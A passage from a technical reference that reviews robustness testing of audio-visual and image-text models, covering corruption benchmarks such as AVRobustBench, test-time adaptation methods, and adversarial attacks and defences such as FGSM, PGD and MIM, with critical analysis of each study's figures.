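before adding it. For an SNR of 20 dB and raw noise of power 1, β is 0.01 for the louder clip and 0.002 for the quieter one.

Two clips with the same SNR can differ in difficulty. SNR is averaged over the whole clip, so if axe strikes fill a tenth of an otherwise silent recording, the SNR during the strikes is 10 dB higher than the stated figure. The sound's frequency range also matters because Gaussian noise spreads its power evenly over all frequencies. A whistle that occupies one-eightieth of the full range overlaps with only one-eightieth of the noise power, an advantage of about 19 dB.

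The formula also counts any background noise already in the recording as signal, which matters for datasets with built-in noise, such as AV-MNIST. If half of a clip's power is background noise, adding noise at a nominal SNR of 0 dB gives the wanted sound an actual SNR of about −4.8 dB.

### Separate and shared damage in MultiBench

Liang and colleagues divide the corruptions in MultiBench into two groups. Modality-specific imperfections affect each modality separately and imitate its common faults, such as crops and flips for images, misspellings for text and abbreviations in speech. Multimodal imperfections affect several modalities together, for instance by removing the same stretch of time from all of them.

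If a ten-second clip loses its sound from second 2 to second 4 and its picture from second 6 to second 8, at least one modality is available at every moment. If it loses both from second 2 to second 4, neither modality records an event in that gap, and no fusion method can recover it.

MultiBench's scale from 0 to 1 needs care in audio tests where the noise level is the standard deviation of the added noise. For a waveform with an RMS level of 0.1, the noise is as strong as the sound at a noise level of 0.1 and stronger over the remaining nine-tenths of the scale. The signal-to-noise ratio falls to −20 dB at a noise level of 1, or to −34 dB if the waveform's RMS level is 0.02. Since MultiBench summarises robustness as an area across the whole scale, the result would mostly describe performance in very heavy noise.

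After adjusting for clean scores, Liang and colleagues name CCA and MVAE, along with the transformer MulT, as accurate methods that lose accuracy quickly. CCA rewards a model during training when its predictions from the two modalities correlate. It may be weak because the modalities rarely disagree in clean training data, so the model learns little about which one to rely on when they do.

Another method in the collection, MCTN, learns to translate one modality into another during training, and then takes only one modality at test time. Noise in the other modalities can't affect it then, but it has no other input to rely on if that one is noisy.

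### Rain on the lens and in the microphone

Maharana and colleagues' benchmark, AVRobustBench, corrupts audio and video at the same time and in matching ways. It includes VGGSound-2C, Kinetics-2C, the corrupted copy of AudioSet, and EpicKitchens-2C. The last of these has 205 first-person kitchen videos averaging 7.4 minutes, and a model has to name the verb and noun of each action.

The table lists the 15 corruptions with the accuracy of CAV-MAE at the highest severity. CAV-MAE encodes a spectrogram of the sound and a single video frame separately, then processes them together in a joint encoder. Its clean accuracy is 65.5% on VGGSound and 88.1% on Kinetics-Sounds. (These scores come from the paper's adaptation experiments, because its detailed results for CAV-MAE on VGGSound-2C repeat the row for another model.)

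| Corruption | Picture | Sound | VGGSound-2C, % | Kinetics-2C, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Random noise in every pixel | Gaussian noise | 20.4 | 51.3 |
| Impulse | Scattered wrong pixels | Scattered extreme values | 23.7 | 48.8 |
| Shot | Noise like that of a dim photograph | Poisson noise | 20.7 | 51.3 |
| Speckle | Stronger noise in brighter pixels | Stronger noise in louder moments | 25.3 | 46.9 |
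| Compression | JPEG artefacts | Coarsely rounded frequency components | 17.3 | 44.9 |
| Snow | Snowflakes | Falling snow | 25.1 | 47.9 |
| Frost | Ice crystals | Gritty scraping | 46.8 | 60.0 |
| Spatter | Splashes | Dripping taps | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Wind | Motion blur | Gusts | 50.2 | 68.8 |
| Rain | Bluish drops | Hard rainfall | 29.9 | 58.5 |
| Underwater | Blue-green tint and blur | Muffled underwater noise | 42.2 | 61.5 |
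| Concert | Changed brightness | Loud music | 47.6 | 66.8 |
| Smoke | Grey haze | Sirens and alarms | 32.9 | 48.2 |
| Crowd | People blocking part of the view | Talking and cheering | 47.7 | 74.8 |
| Interference | Rotation by up to 35 degrees | Half of the sound silenced | 54.9 | 79.4 |
| Mean | | | 35.5 | 58.2 |

For 13 of the corruptions, the five severities are signal-to-noise ratios of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 dB, so the RMS level of the noise is 1%, 3%, 10%, 32% and 100% of the sound's level. Compression instead reduces the number of values each frequency component can take, from 2²⁴ down to 4. Interference silences between 10% and 50% of the recording.

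Every model's score falls further below its clean score as severity rises, usually steadily. The decline levels off at high severities under Interference, while the accuracy of TBN, one of the two kitchen models, drops sharply after severity 3 under Compression.

Snow and Frost have the same SNR at severity 5, yet CAV-MAE scores 22 points lower under Snow on VGGSound-2C. The two corruptions also damage the picture differently, so the sound may not explain the gap. Either way, corruptions at severity 5 differ in difficulty, and the mean score would change if the benchmark had more kinds of pixel noise and fewer kinds of weather.

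Maharana and colleagues tested six models on Kinetics-2C. The last column shows the loss above guessing, the measure used earlier in this reference, with a guessing level of 3.1%.

| Model | Clean accuracy, % | Accuracy at severity 5, % | Loss above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquiAV | 86.0 | 63.7 | 27% |
| CAV-MAE | 88.1 | 58.2 | 35% |
| UAVM | 78.1 | 48.1 | 40% |
| ImageBind | 52.5 | 26.8 | 52% |
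| AudioCLIP | 51.0 | 23.6 | 57% |
| Wav2CLIP | 52.7 | 17.3 | 71% |

The bottom three are the general-purpose models, which match sounds and pictures to written labels. Maharana and colleagues tried to improve ImageBind's results by changing its text prompt to mention "a noisy photo" or "a noisy audio", but this made almost no difference except under Interference.

On Kinetics-2C, EquiAV scores 2 points below CAV-MAE on clean inputs but more than 5 points above it on corrupted ones. Maharana and colleagues suggest that this is due to EquiAV's pretraining, which teaches the model how its features should change when the input changes. Their training settings could also explain the result, because they fine-tuned EquiAV for up to 50 epochs (passes through the training data) but trained CAV-MAE for 10 epochs with its encoders frozen. EquiAV's clear advantage is limited to Kinetics-2C, since the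 two models keep almost the same share of their clean scores on VGGSound-2C.

On EpicKitchens-2C, corruption lowers accuracy more for nouns than for verbs. TIM, the stronger of the two models, falls from 67.3% to 49.4% on nouns and from 77.1% to 66.6% on verbs. TBN falls from 47.3% to 25.7% on nouns and from 66.0% to 52.4% on verbs. TIM also uses sound and video from before and after an action, which may help it when the action itself is hard to make out.

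Corruption lowers performance most on tasks that depend on matching sound to picture. Maharana and colleagues had CAV-MAE find the sound that matched a given picture among 1,725 clips from AudioSet. It ranked the right clip first 16.6% of the time with clean pictures and 1.0% with corrupted ones.

They also tested DAVIS, a network that uses video to separate the instruments in a recording. Its signal-to-distortion ratio, which compares the wanted sound with everything else in the output, fell from 11.7 dB to 0.2 dB. At this severity, most of the added noise is about as strong as the recording, so the network would probably score near 0 dB if it left the noise in.

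### One damaged modality or two

Yang, Li and colleagues, who introduced the adaptation method READ in 2024, built two earlier audio-visual corruption sets, Kinetics50-C and VGGSound-C. According to Maharana and colleagues, these sets corrupt one modality at a time, so a model can always use the clean one, and the audio corruptions are unrelated to the visual ones.

Maharana and colleagues ran CAV-MAE on their own data both ways, which shows how much that backup is worth.

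| Damaged input | VGGSound-2C, % | Drop | Kinetics-2C, % | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | – | 88.1 | – |
| Picture | 56.0 | 9.5 | 75.5 | 12.6 |
| Sound | 50.5 | 15.0 | 81.0 | 7.1 |
| Both | 35.5 | 30.0 | 58.2 | 30.0 |

Corrupting both audio and video lowers scores by more than the sum of the drops from corrupting each alone. The difference is 5.5 points on VGGSound-2C and 10.2 on Kinetics-2C. This would be expected if models rely more on one modality when the other is corrupted. A benchmark that corrupts one modality at a time can't measure this extra drop, so a model that does well on it may still fail when both are corrupted, as in a storm.

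The table also confirms that the dominant modality differs between the datasets, since corrupted audio does more harm on VGGSound and corrupted video does more harm on Kinetics-Sounds.

These results show how much corrupting the frames and soundtrack together lowers scores, but not whether it matters that the two corruptions match. A control could pair raindrops on the frames with sirens on the soundtrack. If the scores stayed the same, matching would add realism without affecting difficulty. The paper reports neither this control nor CAV-MAE's accuracy with the sound removed, which would show whether a noisy soundtrack is worse than none.

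The video and audio corruptions are only loosely matched. Rain has the same severity in both, but the visible drops aren't synchronized with the sound. Four of the six models in the Kinetics-2C table take only one frame as input, so they couldn't detect the mismatch.

### Adapting the model during the test

Test-time adaptation adjusts a deployed model's weights using the stream of unlabelled inputs the model receives. Maharana and colleagues tested seven versions, each of which makes one small update per batch of 16 clips.

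TENT, the simplest version, makes the model's predictions more certain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability the model gives each class. A 50/50 split between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.33. To lower entropy, TENT changes the weights of the model's normalisation layers, which rescale its features.

Updating a model to be more certain of the answers it already favors works if those answers are usually right. Heavy corruption makes many of them wrong, and the update strengthens the wrong ones too. The model can also end up giving the same answer for every input, because that is the easiest way to be certain about all of them.

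The other methods are designed to prevent this. EATA gives more weight to predictions that are fairly certain. READ changes the attention weights in the joint encoder instead of the normalisation layers, so that the model can adjust how much it relies on sound and picture. Maharana and colleagues propose AV2C, which combines the two ideas and also skips clips whose predictions closely resemble the recent average, because those clips would repeat the same update.

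The table shows CAV-MAE's accuracy at severity 5. In the first two columns of results, the model returns to its original weights before each corruption. In the last two, it goes through all 15 corruptions in a row without a reset.

| Method | VGGSound-2C, reset | Kinetics-2C, reset | VGGSound-2C, no reset | Kinetics-2C, no reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 35.5 | 58.2 | 35.5 | 58.2 |
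| TENT | 19.1 | 58.3 | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| RPL | 22.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| SAR | 26.1 | 43.6 | – | – |
| EATA | 43.0 | 61.2 | – | – |
| SuMi | 35.6 | 60.9 | 32.9 | 17.8 |
| READ | 38.7 | 62.3 | 37.0 | 33.9 |
| AV2C | 44.1 | 62.3 | 42.3 | 59.8 |

Without resets, TENT's accuracy settles at about 0.33% on VGGSound-2C and 3.1% on Kinetics-2C. These are almost exactly chance accuracy for the two datasets (1/309 and 1/32), which suggests the model ended up predicting the same class for every input.

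Even the best method, AV2C, regains only 8.5 of the 30 points lost on VGGSound-2C and 4.2 of the 30 lost on Kinetics-2C. When the model resets, its lead over earlier methods is also small, at 1.1 points over EATA on VGGSound-2C and 0.03 over READ on Kinetics-2C. Maharana and colleagues used a learning rate three times as high for AV2C as for READ on Kinetics-2C, so the 0.03-point lead is not evidence that AV2C is the better method.

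AV2C's advantage is clearer without resets, where it is the only one of the four methods tested that stays above the unadapted model on both datasets. This experiment leaves out EATA, which would be the most informative comparison because it came closest to AV2C on VGGSound-2C.

Maharana and colleagues argue that READ does well when one modality stays clean but poorly when both are damaged. Their attention measurements support part of this, since READ shifts more and more attention from sound to pictures on VGGSound-2C, where sound is the more useful input. The accuracy figures fit less well, because READ improves the model most when both modalities are damaged, although its final accuracy is much lower there. On Kinetics-2C, READ gains 1.6 points over no adaptation with damaged pictures, 1.3 with damaged sound and 4.1 with both. On VGGSound-2C, it loses 0.9 points with damaged pictures but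 gains 2.8 with damaged sound and 3.2 with both.

### Blurred photographs and mistyped captions

Qiu and colleagues tested 12 image-text models on five tasks: retrieval, writing captions, generating pictures from text, visual reasoning (deciding whether a sentence describes a pair of pictures) and visual entailment (deciding whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither).

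They damaged pictures in 17 ways, each at five severities. Besides noise, blur, weather and digital faults, these include "stylize", which repaints a photograph in another style and so disrupts its textures. The 16 ways of damaging text fall into three groups:

- Six change characters, for example by hitting a neighbouring key ("bowk" for "bowl") or by imitating a scanner's errors ("app1es").
- Five change words, by replacing, inserting, swapping or deleting them or by adding stray punctuation.
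- Five change the whole sentence, for example by making it formal or by translating it into German and back.

The character and word changes have five severities each and the sentence changes have one, which makes 60 text conditions in total.

Among the image changes, zoom blur, the streaking from a camera that moves quickly towards its subject, harms performance most. Qiu and colleagues say this holds across all five tasks, but the generation task has no input picture to blur, so the evidence comes from four. Frosted-glass blur and changed brightness do the least harm. Among the text changes, character errors, especially neighbouring-key errors and random replacements, do more harm than changes to words or sentences. Adding punctuation or changing the text to formal wording or the active voice has little effect.

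A typing error does more damage than a missing word, probably because language models split text into familiar fragments. A typo such as "bowk" breaks into fragments that the model has rarely seen together, so the model loses the word and gets something misleading in its place, while a deleted word leaves the others intact.

Qiu and colleagues measured the effect on generated pictures by running an object detector on the output of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and counting how many of the expected objects it found. With four pictures per caption, random character replacement reduced the count by 13.3% and formal wording reduced it by 2.1%. These figures depend on the detector's confidence threshold for counting an object. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 cut the loss from character replacement to 6.6%.

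Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models are more sensitive to damaged pictures than to damaged text, but the comparison is uneven. They used a separate language model to check whether each altered sentence stayed close in meaning to the original. If it didn't, they altered the sentence again, up to 100 times, and removed it if no version passed. They describe no such filter for pictures. The text average also includes mild changes, such as formal wording. A fairer comparison would match the damage by how much it slows down or misleads human readers and viewers.

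The same weak points appeared in models that take only images or only text. Zoom blur still severely degraded most image models, and character errors harmed text models most. Adding a second modality therefore doesn't seem to remove the faults of the encoders a model starts with.

The paper's ranking of models is less clear. Qiu and colleagues report that CLIP without fine-tuning is the most robust to damaged pictures, but later state that BLIP has the lowest relative drop for both pictures and text. The result for text is consistent, and they suggest that BLIP benefits from learning to write captions as well as match them to pictures.

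### Models that answer in words

Maharana and colleagues also tested two audio-visual language models, VideoLLaMA-2 and PandaGPT, which take a clip and a written question and reply in text. The averages below are calculated from their scores for the 15 corruptions at severity 5.

| Model | VGGSound clean, % | VGGSound-2C, % | Kinetics-Sounds clean, % | Kinetics-2C, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA-2 | 55.8 | 33.8 | 76.4 | 45.9 |
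| PandaGPT | 11.9 | 5.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |

VideoLLaMA-2 keeps about 60% of its clean score on both VGGSound-2C and Kinetics-2C, while CAV-MAE keeps 54% and 66%, respectively. So the language model isn't clearly more or less robust than the classifier. The two models are weak against different corruptions. Under Compression on VGGSound-2C, VideoLLaMA-2 scores 39.9% and CAV-MAE 17.3%, but under Smoke on Kinetics-2C, VideoLLaMA-2 scores 18.0% and CAV-MAE 48.2%.

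Some of the errors may come from the scoring. The models answer in free text, and a text encoder picks the label closest in meaning. The Kinetics-2C question lists the 32 possible actions, but for VGGSound-2C the models must name the VGGSound class without a list. PandaGPT scores so low on clean inputs that its robustness is hard to measure. The two models date from 2023 and 2024, and later systems are much stronger, so these scores are a poor guide to how current ones would do.

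### Whether the right answer survives

A drop in score counts as a failure only if the corrupted example still has the same correct answer. Maharana and colleagues checked this with 30 volunteers, who each watched 30 clips from VGGSound-2C at severity 5 and chose from 20 labels. The volunteers chose correctly about 89% of the time. They found clips with digital noise slightly harder, and clips with corruptions such as crowds very easy.

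This is good evidence that people can still recognise most of the clips. Their 89% isn't directly comparable with CAV-MAE's 35.5%, because the volunteers chose from 20 labels and the model from 309, so guessing would score 5% for them and 0.3% for the model. The researchers also picked the 30 clips by hand, about two for each of the 15 corruptions. Testing the model on the same clips and 20 options would take a few minutes and allow a direct comparison.

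Qiu and colleagues asked ten volunteers to each judge whether 5,000 damaged image-text pairs from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, still matched. The volunteers accepted 99% of them as matching. Qiu and colleagues don't mention including mismatched pairs, and without those, a volunteer who always said yes would have scored 100%.

The check also covers only captions, where small changes usually don't matter. In visual reasoning, deleting "two" from "two dogs are running" can change whether the sentence is true. On Hateful Memes, a few words can separate a hateful meme from a harmless one, so a test that swaps words would need someone to relabel the memes.

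Added sounds can change the right answer too. The Smoke corruption adds sirens and alarms to every soundtrack, and VGGSound has classes for sirens. A model that answers "fire truck siren" correctly identifies a sound in the clip but is marked wrong. AudioSet allows several labels per clip, but when rain is added to a clip, its labels aren't updated to include it.

Using a fixed SNR makes the corrupted clips less like real recordings. Real rain drowns out a whisper but not a chainsaw, because its loudness doesn't depend on the other sounds. At severity 5, Snow makes falling snowflakes as loud as the rest of the clip, even if the clip contains a chainsaw. EpicKitchens-2C also applies Snow to clips filmed in kitchens. A fixed noise level would be closer to what an outdoor microphone records, but a fixed SNR tests clips more equally.

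Overlaid noise also leaves out how people and equipment react to real noise. People speak louder in a crowd, and many cameras adjust their exposure and microphone level automatically. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their changes are all synthetic and suggest studying real shifts next.

Collecting clips filmed in real rain would solve this, but no dry version of the same clip would exist for comparison. One compromise would be to play the test clips on a screen and loudspeaker in a noisy place and record them again, which would make the damage real while keeping a clean original of every clip.

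## Tests with adversarial perturbations

An adversarial test searches for the small input change that lowers a particular model's accuracy most, so its result depends on the quality of the search as well as on the model. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on what the model would score against the best possible attacker. An attack that lowers accuracy to 5% shows that the model is that weak, but if accuracy stays at 60%, the model may be robust or the test may have missed a better attack.

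### One step, ten steps and momentum

Tian and Xu's one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies the separate budgets for sound and frame as follows:

x_a′ = x_a + ε_a × sign(∇_a L)

x_v′ = x_v + ε_v × sign(∇_v L)

The gradient ∇_a L gives how fast the loss L changes as each number in the recording increases, and ∇_v L does the same for the frame. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient. The value ε limits the largest change to any single number, which is the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation.

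In a real network, the slope changes between the original input and the edge of the budget, but FGSM treats it as constant. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step takes any number further than ε from its original value, PGD moves that number back to the limit. The momentum-based iterative method (MIM) also keeps a running average of earlier gradients, so a single contrary gradient doesn't reverse the direction of the search. Tian and Xu use ten steps for both.

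All three attacks are white-box attacks because they need the network's weights. A black-box attacker, who lacks the weights, can compute the perturbations on a substitute network and hope they also fool the target.

### Attacking the sound, the frame or both

In their main comparison, Tian and Xu set ε to 0.12 when attacking one input and to 0.06 for each input when attacking both. Their tests of defences and their tests on AVE use 0.06 throughout. The table gives the accuracy of the undefended audio-visual network.

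| Dataset and attack | ε for one input | Clean, % | Sound attacked, % | Frame attacked, % | Both attacked, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-Sounds, FGSM | 0.12 | 72.42 | 33.38 | 15.08 | 8.18 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, PGD | 0.12 | 72.42 | 6.22 | 1.90 | 0.77 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, MIM | 0.12 | 72.42 | 3.87 | 1.55 | 0.32 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, MIM | 0.06 | 72.42 | 11.18 | 9.63 | 0.32 |
| AVE, FGSM | 0.06 | 70.40 | 40.55 | 24.88 | 8.71 |
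| AVE, PGD | 0.06 | 70.40 | 20.15 | 11.44 | 1.99 |
| AVE, MIM | 0.06 | 70.40 | 15.17 | 10.20 | 0.25 |

MIM lowers accuracy the most in every column, and the choice of attack matters more than the size of the budget. On Kinetics-Sounds, doubling ε for an FGSM attack on the sound lowers accuracy from 36.40% to 33.38%, while switching from FGSM to MIM at the smaller budget lowers it to 11.18%. A paper that tested only FGSM would have reported that the network keeps half of its accuracy under an attack on the sound, but under MIM it keeps about 15% of its accuracy.

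### Does a second modality weaken a model?

Tian and Xu conclude that combining sound and picture can reduce robustness, but they support this with two kinds of comparison. When they attack only one input, they compare the attacked joint network with an unattacked unimodal one. For example, under a MIM attack on the sound at the larger budget, the joint network scores 3.87% and the frame-only network 66.08%. When they attack both inputs, they compare the joint network with attacked unimodal networks.

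Both comparisons are reasonable, but they measure different things. The table shows both for Kinetics-Sounds at ε = 0.06, with FGSM first and MIM second in each pair.

| Attacker alters | Joint network, % | Frame-only network, % | Sound-only network, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.42 | 66.08 | 35.99 |
| Sound | 36.40 / 11.18 | 66.08 | 1.87 / 0.10 |
| Frame | 26.35 / 9.63 | 18.72 / 5.77 | 35.99 |
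| Both | 8.09 / 0.32 | 18.72 / 5.77 | 1.87 / 0.10 |

When attackers can alter only the frame, adding sound to a frame-only network raises accuracy under attack from 18.72% to 26.35% with FGSM and from 5.77% to 9.63% with MIM. When they can alter the sound, adding it lowers accuracy under attack, whether or not they can also alter the frame. The claim that integration weakens robustness therefore holds only when attackers can alter the added input.

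The results on the other datasets mostly agree. When only the frame is attacked, the joint network scores higher than the frame-only network in all six combinations of three datasets and two attacks. When both inputs are attacked, it scores lower in five of the six. The exception is FGSM on MIT-MUSIC, where the joint network scores 15.38% and the frame-only network 11.54%, a difference of four videos out of 104. Under MIM on the same dataset, the joint network scores zero.

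Adding sound to this network is worthwhile only if attackers alter the sound in fewer than about one clip in ten. If MIM alters the sound in a share q of clips, the joint network scores 72.42 − 61.24q, which falls below the frame-only network's 66.08 once q exceeds about 0.10.

In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models Against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) found that an attack on any single modality can override correct information from several untouched ones in standard fusion models.

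### Five ways of joining the features

Tian and Xu also compared five fusion steps on MIT-MUSIC under FGSM:

- Sum adds the two lists of 512 features.
- Concat joins them end to end.
- FiLM uses the sound features to scale and shift the frame features.
- Gated-Sum turns each list into multipliers between 0 and 1, applies them to the other list, and adds the results.
- Gated-Concat does the same but joins the results end to end.

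| Fusion | Clean, % | Sound attacked, % | Frame attacked, % | Both attacked, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 88.46 | 35.58 | 45.19 | 3.85 |
| Concat | 88.46 | 51.92 | 45.19 | 15.38 |
| FiLM | 83.65 | 28.85 | 39.42 | 3.85 |
| Gated-Sum | 89.42 | 33.65 | 44.23 | 4.81 |
| Gated-Concat | 89.42 | 45.19 | 43.27 | 13.46 |

They suggest that more interaction between sound and picture during fusion may weaken robustness when both are attacked. The table doesn't support this explanation well. Gated-Concat, which lets each modality rescale the other, scores 13.46%, while Sum, which has no such interaction, scores only 3.85%.

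The weights of the final classifier may explain the results better. After Concat, the classifier computes W_a f_a + W_v f_v, with separate weights for the sound features f_a and the frame features f_v. After Sum, it computes W(f_a + f_v), which is W f_a + W f_v, so both modalities share one set of weights. The two methods that keep separate weights do best when the sound or both inputs are attacked. Sum and Concat perform equally well when only the frame is attacked.

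This evidence is still weak. With both inputs under attack, Concat classifies 16 of the 104 test videos correctly and Sum classifies four, and another training run could change those counts. The comparison also needs repeating with MIM, which reduces Concat's accuracy to zero when it attacks both inputs.

### Why equal ε is not equal difficulty

The budgets ε_a and ε_v limit different quantities, so setting them equal does not ensure a fair comparison. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.06 allows each colour value to change by about 15 of the usual 255 levels. If the software first standardises the image, commonly by dividing by about 0.225, the same budget allows a change of only about 3 levels.

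FGSM changes every sample in an audio waveform by exactly ε, so the RMS level of the change is also ε. A change of 0.06 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 4.4 dB in a clip with an RMS level of 0.1. In a quieter clip with a level of 0.02, the ratio is −9.5 dB, and the noise is about three times the level of the sound. A listener would notice that noise at once, even if the matching change to the picture were hard to see.

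The paper leaves the actual attack strength unclear, because its charts of accuracy against attack strength stop at 0.012 while its tables use 0.06 and 0.12. If the tables overstate ε by a factor of ten, the louder clip would have a ratio of 24.4 dB, and its hiss would be much quieter. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the code and report the sound budget in decibels.

The inputs also differ in how many numbers an attacker can change. The recording has 66,150, and a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, a common input size for ResNet18, has 150,528. Small changes that all push in the harmful direction add up, as the first section's calculation showed, so at the same ε a longer input gives the attacker more small changes to combine.

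In Tian and Xu's results for FGSM at ε = 0.06 on Kinetics-Sounds, the frame-only network keeps 28% of its clean accuracy and the sound-only network keeps 5%. The sound encoder may be more fragile, or ε = 0.06 may be an effectively larger perturbation for sound than for images. A fairer comparison would plot accuracy against perturbation budget for each modality and mark the point on each curve where people start to notice the change.

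### AudioSet and Kinetics-Sounds with a different budget

Li and colleagues measure ε with the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so ε limits the combined change across all the input values. They set ε to 0.1 for each modality and run PGD for 20 steps. Changing all 66,150 values in one of Tian and Xu's recordings by 0.06 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 15. An ε of 0.1 in the ℓ2 norm can therefore allow a much smaller change than an ε of 0.06 in a different norm.

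Their network also takes video and a spectrogram-like summary of the sound instead of a single frame and the raw audio. Like Tian and Xu's network, it concatenates the features from separate encoders.

| Attacked input | AudioSet, mAP | Kinetics-Sounds, accuracy | Kinetics-Sounds, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.427 | 86.5% | 0.853 |
| Sound | 0.310 | 85.6% | 0.851 |
| Video | 0.339 | 6.6% | 0.541 |
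| Both | 0.182 | 5.0% | 0.513 |

Mean average precision falls by 57% on AudioSet, from 0.427 to 0.182, and by 40% on Kinetics-Sounds, even though accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds falls from 86.5% to 5.0%. An attack can lower accuracy sharply just by pushing the correct action from first place to second. Mean average precision measures how clips rank against each other for each action, and clips of chopping wood may still get higher scores for "chopping wood" than other clips do.

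In Li and colleagues' test on Kinetics-Sounds, attacking the sound lowered the score by less than one point. Tian and Xu's network lost at least half of its accuracy when they attacked the sound on a dataset with the same name. Li and colleagues' network probably makes little use of the sound, as they also suggest when they describe video as decisive on this dataset. The budget for the sound attack might instead have been too small, but this is less likely because on AudioSet the attack cut a sound-only network's score from 0.383 to 0.183. A sound-only baseline on Kinetics-Sounds would have helped to decide between these explanations.

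The AudioSet figures also fit the pattern in Tian and Xu's results. Adding video helps when only the sound is attacked, since the joint network scores 0.310 and the sound-only network 0.183. When only the video is attacked, the joint network scores 0.339, below the 0.383 of the sound-only network, which the attack doesn't affect. When both are attacked, the joint network scores 0.182, almost the same as the attacked sound-only network.

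Li and colleagues observed that sound classes with simple waveforms, such as sirens and bells, are harder to attack than those with complex waveforms, such as traffic. Average robustness on a dataset therefore depends partly on its mix of classes.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

A black-box attacker depends on transfer, which means that changes computed on one model also fool another. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, measured this with eight models, built from two picture encoders, two sound encoders and two fusion steps (sum and concatenation). They trained them on Kinetics-Sounds. (The paper gives the size of the dataset as "1,551,610 second video clips", presumably Tian and Xu's 15,516 clips of 10 seconds with the numbers run together.)

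In tests by Zhang and colleagues, FGSM examples made on one model fooled that model up to 78.3% of the time and the other seven 31.7% of the time on average. They define the success rate as the share of altered clips that the target misclassifies. The 31.7% is hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes clips that the target already got wrong before the attack. If it does, 31.7% would mean that the attack did very little to a network like Tian and Xu's, which misclassifies 27.6% of clips with no attack.

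Their temporal attack tries to transfer better between networks by exploiting the repetition in video. Someone chopping wood looks and sounds much the same from one second to the next, and different networks probably rely on what stays constant. The attack raises the loss while keeping the altered clip's features as steady as possible over time. It also computes gradients on blurred, masked or rescaled copies of the clip, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on details that only one network uses.

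Their modality attack also pushes the sound features and picture features of a clip apart. The idea came from an experiment in which they masked parts of the sound and picture, either at the same moments or at different ones, and found a small difference in transfer. To support the idea, they compared four existing attacks and found that those that transferred better left the two sets of features less alike. This comparison is weak evidence that the misalignment causes the transfer, because it covers only four attacks, which also differ in other ways. Combining the temporal and modality attacks on a single model gave a success rate of 95.2% across all eight models.

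They then made examples on seven models at once and tried them on the eighth. All of their own attacks succeeded 100% of the time, and plain FGSM succeeded 79.9% of the time on average against the models that use concatenation, which had resisted single-model attacks relatively well. This test of transfer is less demanding than it sounds, because each of the target's three components also appears in three of the seven models, and three of the seven differ from the target in only one component. A real attacker may not know any of the target's components.

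Zhang and colleagues also report that these ensemble attacks did better than white-box attacks on the same models. An attacker who has the weights can also run the ensemble attack, so the white-box figures must understate how vulnerable the models are. Their many-step version of FGSM did not always beat the one-step version, even on the model whose gradients it used, which also suggests that the attacks searched poorly for perturbations. By contrast, the ten-step attacks on Tian and Xu's undefended joint network always did more damage than FGSM.

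### Testing a defence

Tian and Xu's defence has two parts. During training, a penalty makes a clip's sound and frame features less similar, which is meant to group the examples of each class more tightly within each modality. At test time, the network rebuilds each feature list as a combination of a few stored lists from clean training clips, then averages the rebuilt list with the original. This should move an attacked clip's features back towards those of clean clips.

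The table gives accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds at ε = 0.06, again with FGSM first and MIM second. PCL is the earlier defence that hardly uses the audio.

| Network | Clean, % | Sound attacked, % | Frame attacked, % | Both attacked, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 72.42 | 36.40 / 11.18 | 26.35 / 9.63 | 8.09 / 0.32 |
| PCL | 64.50 | 63.43 / 62.98 | 29.28 / 20.26 | 28.67 / 19.97 |
| Full defence | 71.33 | 55.96 / 44.72 | 30.57 / 16.04 | 24.90 / 9.99 |

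The full defence lowers clean accuracy by about one point and helps most when only the sound is attacked. The effects are similar on AVE, where it raises accuracy under MIM from 15.17% to 52.99% with the sound attacked, from 10.20% to 14.43% with the frame attacked and from 0.25% to 11.44% with both attacked. However, when only the sound is attacked, the defended network scores lower than the frame-only network on both datasets. Under MIM on Kinetics-Sounds, PCL also has the better relative improvement (RI) score, 19.44 against 15.45.

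Tian and Xu's explanation that their training penalty protects the network by making the sound and frame features less similar is open to doubt. They also trained a network to make these features more similar. On Kinetics-Sounds, with FGSM attacking both inputs, that network scored 21.46%, compared with 21.62% for the network trained to make them less similar. If opposite penalties give the same protection there, dissimilarity can't be the reason for it. But when only the sound was attacked, the network with less similar features scored 52.42% and the one with more similar features scored 34.95%.

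They tested the defence with the same general attacks they had used on the undefended network. An attacker who knows about a defence can do better. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and FGSM has no direction to follow. The network looks safe, but the attacker can compute the gradient as if there were no rounding and then check which changes survive the rounding.

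The strongest attack on an undefended model can be a weak test of a multimodal defence. For example, a defence that rejects a clip when its audio and visual features disagree would probably catch many examples from Zhang and colleagues' modality attack, which pushes those features apart. An attacker who knew about the check would instead raise the loss while keeping the features in agreement.

Changing the attack has already changed one ranking of defences. Li and colleagues proposed a form of mix-up, which trains the network on blends of two clips, with sound, picture and label mixed in the same proportions (for example, 70% chopping wood and 30% tap dancing). They compared it with adversarial training, which generates attacks against the current model and trains it to label the altered examples correctly. With both inputs under attack on AudioSet, the undefended network scored 0.182, adversarial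 training 0.199 and mix-up 0.234. Mix-up also preserved more of the score on clean inputs, with 0.424 against 0.397 for adversarial training.

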